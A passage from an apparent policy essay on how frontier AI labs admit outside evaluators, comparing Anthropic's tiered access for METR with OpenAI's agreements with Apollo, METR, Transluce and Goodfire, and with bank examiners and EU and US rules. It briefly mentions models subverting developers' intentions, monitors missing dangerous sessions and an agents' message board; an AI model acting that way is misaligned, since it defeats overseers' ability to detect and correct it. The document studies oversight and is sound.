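Outsiders had worked with the labs before, but under tighter restrictions. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. For an October 2025 review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, METR received written answers, interviews with key employees and internal documents, but Anthropic chose which documents to share.

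On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment, and stop them from getting into other systems unintentionally;
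2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

This resembles the Three Lines Model that banks use. But the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) applies the word "independent" only to the outside auditor and the board committee, so a lab could satisfy the second layer with a team that reports to the head of research.

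The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to examine.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. CNA describes three tiers of access:

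- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can dispute in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with roughly the same publication rights as in the second tier.

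METR was the only organisation in the third tier at the time of the announcement. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

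METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. Suppose METR found that a monitor had missed 40 of 2,000 dangerous sessions because of the model's architecture. Anthropic could make METR remove the explanation, but METR could still publish the 2% failure rate, disclose that it had left something out, and say whether it thought the redaction was justified.

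These terms are much better for METR than the June terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, and they may have taken some negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that labs let outside evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

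SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic has to approve SecureBio's findings before they become public, but says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. CNA reports that every partnership except METR's is at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

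### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has its own subject, and thezvi quotes the terms at length:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would give it away if they did.
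- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors, but not on its scope.
- **Transluce**, which studies how AI systems behave, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027.
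- **Goodfire**, a company that analyses the internal workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Only the first three are assessments in the usual sense. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Helping researchers repair a model is useful, but it gives the helper a stake in the repaired model.

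OpenAI gives the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each group's access depends on its assessment. Apollo Research, for example, will first receive selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. In September, Apollo had called for access equivalent to an employee's, which would be much broader.

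Contact with staff is more restricted. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo can have substantive conversations with. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before going further, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an approved engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning during training, Apollo would first look for evidence in the records it can see. If it found none, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but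 it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

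| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Length | CNA reports no end date | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | One agreed subject for each organisation |
| Access to systems | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and tools, depending on the subject |
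| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and whatever the agreed assessment does not need |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to employees on an approved list |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports; Transluce can't publish results on internal models |
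| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

### Whether the access matches the promise

Critics say OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Thezvi calls the access "nothing like employee level" and notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

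OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Both sides have a point, because they measure the agreements against different promises. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the Accord. thezvi considers this plausible, since the Accord asks only for an independent outsider to assess whether a company's controls work. The agreements don't meet Altman's September pledge, which was more ambitious.

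A narrow scope is most harmful when nobody knows where the danger is. An evaluator who could read OpenAI's staff messages and speak to anyone might have heard about the agents' message board, which one team had noticed in May. One whose agreement covered a single training run probably wouldn't have, however good her access to it. But agreeing on a subject in advance helps a small team finish, and Apollo's four claims are specific enough for readers to tell whether it has answered them.

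### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and CNA reports that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence. A lab can get a more favourable result by choosing a lenient evaluator, even if every evaluator is honest and nobody changes a finding. Suppose three equally honest organisations would object to 30%, 20% and 10% of a lab's plans. The lab could expect objections to 20% of its plans if somebody else picked one of the three at random, but only 10% if it picked the most lenient itself.

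METR's record suggests that Anthropic hasn't simply picked the most agreeable reviewer. Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other organisation five months after METR criticised Anthropic's February report on automated research, and METR published another critical review three weeks after the announcement. But a reviewer that expects to need the same access next year still has a reason to word its criticism carefully.

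Payment creates a similar problem. METR accepts no compensation for this work, although METR's *Featured Research* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens for using them. METR is therefore largely but not completely independent of the labs' money. If a lab withdrew access, METR could still pay its staff from donations but would have much less to study.

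Accenture has a weaker claim to independence. Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic itself believes evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on any single client, but it still has a reason to please Anthropic.

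The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal shows that Goodfire can turn down a lab's money, but a company that a lab recently tried to buy is still an unusual choice for an independent assessor.

### A few people in a large company

Anthropic has given six people from METR inside access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, because they would have to read internal risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results while also designing their own evaluations. In his experience, small security audit teams find real problems in the areas they have time to examine, and nobody examines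 the rest.

With a flagship release every eight weeks, six people have 48 person-weeks between releases. That is 16 times the work in METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, so the team could examine a few questions in depth but couldn't cover cybersecurity, biology, automated research, incidents and everyday safety practices equally well. METR has struggled to hire researchers and has now taken on assessments at OpenAI too.

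A small team can partly make up for this by choosing its subjects unpredictably. If Anthropic's staff don't know which training run or incident METR will examine next, they have a reason to keep all their records in order. That works only if METR chooses the subjects itself, which its terms at Anthropic seem to allow. Krell suggests watching whether Anthropic admits more evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and called the arrangement exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for.

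More evaluators would also mean more people and organisations that could leak or lose secrets. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either incident. The incidents give some support to the labs' worries and are a reason to have evaluators work on the lab's own laptops, as METR does at Anthropic, but they are a weaker reason to stop evaluators from talking to employees.

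### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way banking regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is good on access, because METR's staff could gain the same advantages at Anthropic that inspectors have in a bank. An inspector who works there every day learns whom to ask, sees documents before managers polish them for outsiders, and can compare what the bank says with what it does.

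Bank examiners, however, get their authority from the law. A bank can't refuse to admit them, choose more lenient ones or dismiss them, and the regulator can order it to correct the problems they find. Anthropic invited METR and decided what internal information METR could see. If METR found that a safeguard didn't work, it could tell the executives and the public, but Anthropic would decide what to do about it.

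METR can publish its findings. Bank examiners generally can't, because regulators keep most examination findings confidential to avoid frightening depositors. Publishing makes up for METR's lack of formal power as long as customers, investors or governments respond to the findings. It helps less when a finding is hard for outsiders to understand, or when rival labs have the same weakness.

Krell thinks the comparison with bank examiners is unfavourable to Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. Rotation matters because an examiner who spends years among the same bankers may come to share their assumptions. METR's six employees will work alongside the staff whose judgements they are supposed to question, so METR may eventually need to rotate them too.

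Legal authority doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Those supervisors had the access and powers that METR lacks. For AI labs, the case suggests that it matters how quickly someone has to act on an evaluator's findings, as well as how much the evaluator can see.

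### Government testers

Governments already do some outside testing. Anthropic works with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It values their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which helps them test particular kinds of attack. Few private evaluators know as much about how a hostile state might use a model.

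Government testers don't need a lab's money or its future business, but they usually need its cooperation. In June 2026 Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm sees the Accord, announced three months later, as a move in the other direction, towards companies policing themselves.

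A government may also want a particular result, because it is a customer for the model or wants its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. Government testing tends to focus on national security, so it doesn't replace an evaluator who examines how a lab handles warnings from its own staff.

### What the law requires

The European Union has gone further than the Accord in specifying who inside a company should be responsible for what. Its AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later. The July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google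 signed the whole Code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

| Responsibility | Typical holder |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A board committee |
| Managing the risk in day-to-day work | Senior executives and the managers under them |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | A chief risk officer or similar executive |
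| Assuring the board that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar |

Under one legal text, the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for core business that could create it, such as research or product development. This rule applies to one senior post, not to every tester. At OpenAI, safety teams report through Mia Glaese to Mark Chen, who leads research. That doesn't break the rule by itself, but the company should have someone outside that reporting line to monitor the work.

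Signatories should have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. The Code makes two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It also does not need them if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

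Labs that release a new flagship model every eight weeks could often use the first exception, because each model resembles the last. They could also use the second, because there are few qualified evaluators. The Code expects companies to give outside evaluators enough access, information and time, but how much is enough depends on the case. For a small update, evaluators might only need to prompt the model. For a model with new dangerous abilities, they might need to inspect its parameters and the company's internal records.

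New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. They also have to disclose how they use outside evaluators but don't have to use any, so a lab could comply by explaining that its own staff do all the testing.

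SB 813 was one of two California bills from February 2025 that dealt with the auditors themselves. As introduced, it proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. These certifiers would have to show how they would stay independent of the AI industry. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that had it would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model. This would give labs a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the least demanding certifier, so much would depend on the attorney general's willingness to withdraw approval from lax ones.

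AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a public register before doing certain audits, and giving people a way to report misconduct. A register makes it easier to check an auditor's record, but the lab still hires the auditor. To fully answer the objection that labs choose their own evaluators, a rule would have to take that choice away from them, for example by having a public body assign evaluators.

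### Whether outsiders can replace internal separation

If outside evaluators can see nearly everything, it may seem unnecessary to keep a lab's own evaluators separate from its developers. The outside evaluators work for a different employer, and no development manager sets their pay. They can also publish a finding that the lab's executives have rejected, which an employee normally can't.

Much of what outside evaluators examine comes from the lab's own evaluators. According to METR, Anthropic's February report on automated research relied on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff. METR could call this evidence inadequate, but it couldn't ask the staff better questions. Embedded evaluators can run more of their own tests, but six people can't recreate the work of several departments. They still need insiders who measure the right things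 and record the results candidly.

Outside evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, and Thezvi points out that, whether or not the dismissals were right, they may discourage others from sharing information with outside evaluators. Employees with a protected reporting line would have less to fear. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR like colleagues should also help, if managers follow it when the findings are bad.

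Finally, someone inside the lab has to act on what outsiders find. In the earlier comparison with invented figures, a separate internal team with developers' help had a 65% chance of getting the lab to deal with a danger. Suppose an outside team is equally likely to find the danger (0.85) and reports it candidly 99% of the time, but the lab acts in time on only half of those reports. The overall chance is then 0.85 × 0.99 × 0.5, or 42%. If the outsiders instead make executives more likely to listen to the internal team, raising that chance from 0.8 to 0.9, the internal team's overall chance rises to 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 73%. On these assumptions, outsiders are more useful supporting separate internal evaluators than replacing them.

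The Accord likewise has an outside auditor in addition to an internal checking team. Executives who are short of staff may treat outside evaluators as a reason to weaken the internal team. Outside evaluators could detect this if their agreements let them study how the lab makes decisions. OpenAI intends to tell Transluce how its evaluation results inform release decisions, for the assessment planned for early 2027.
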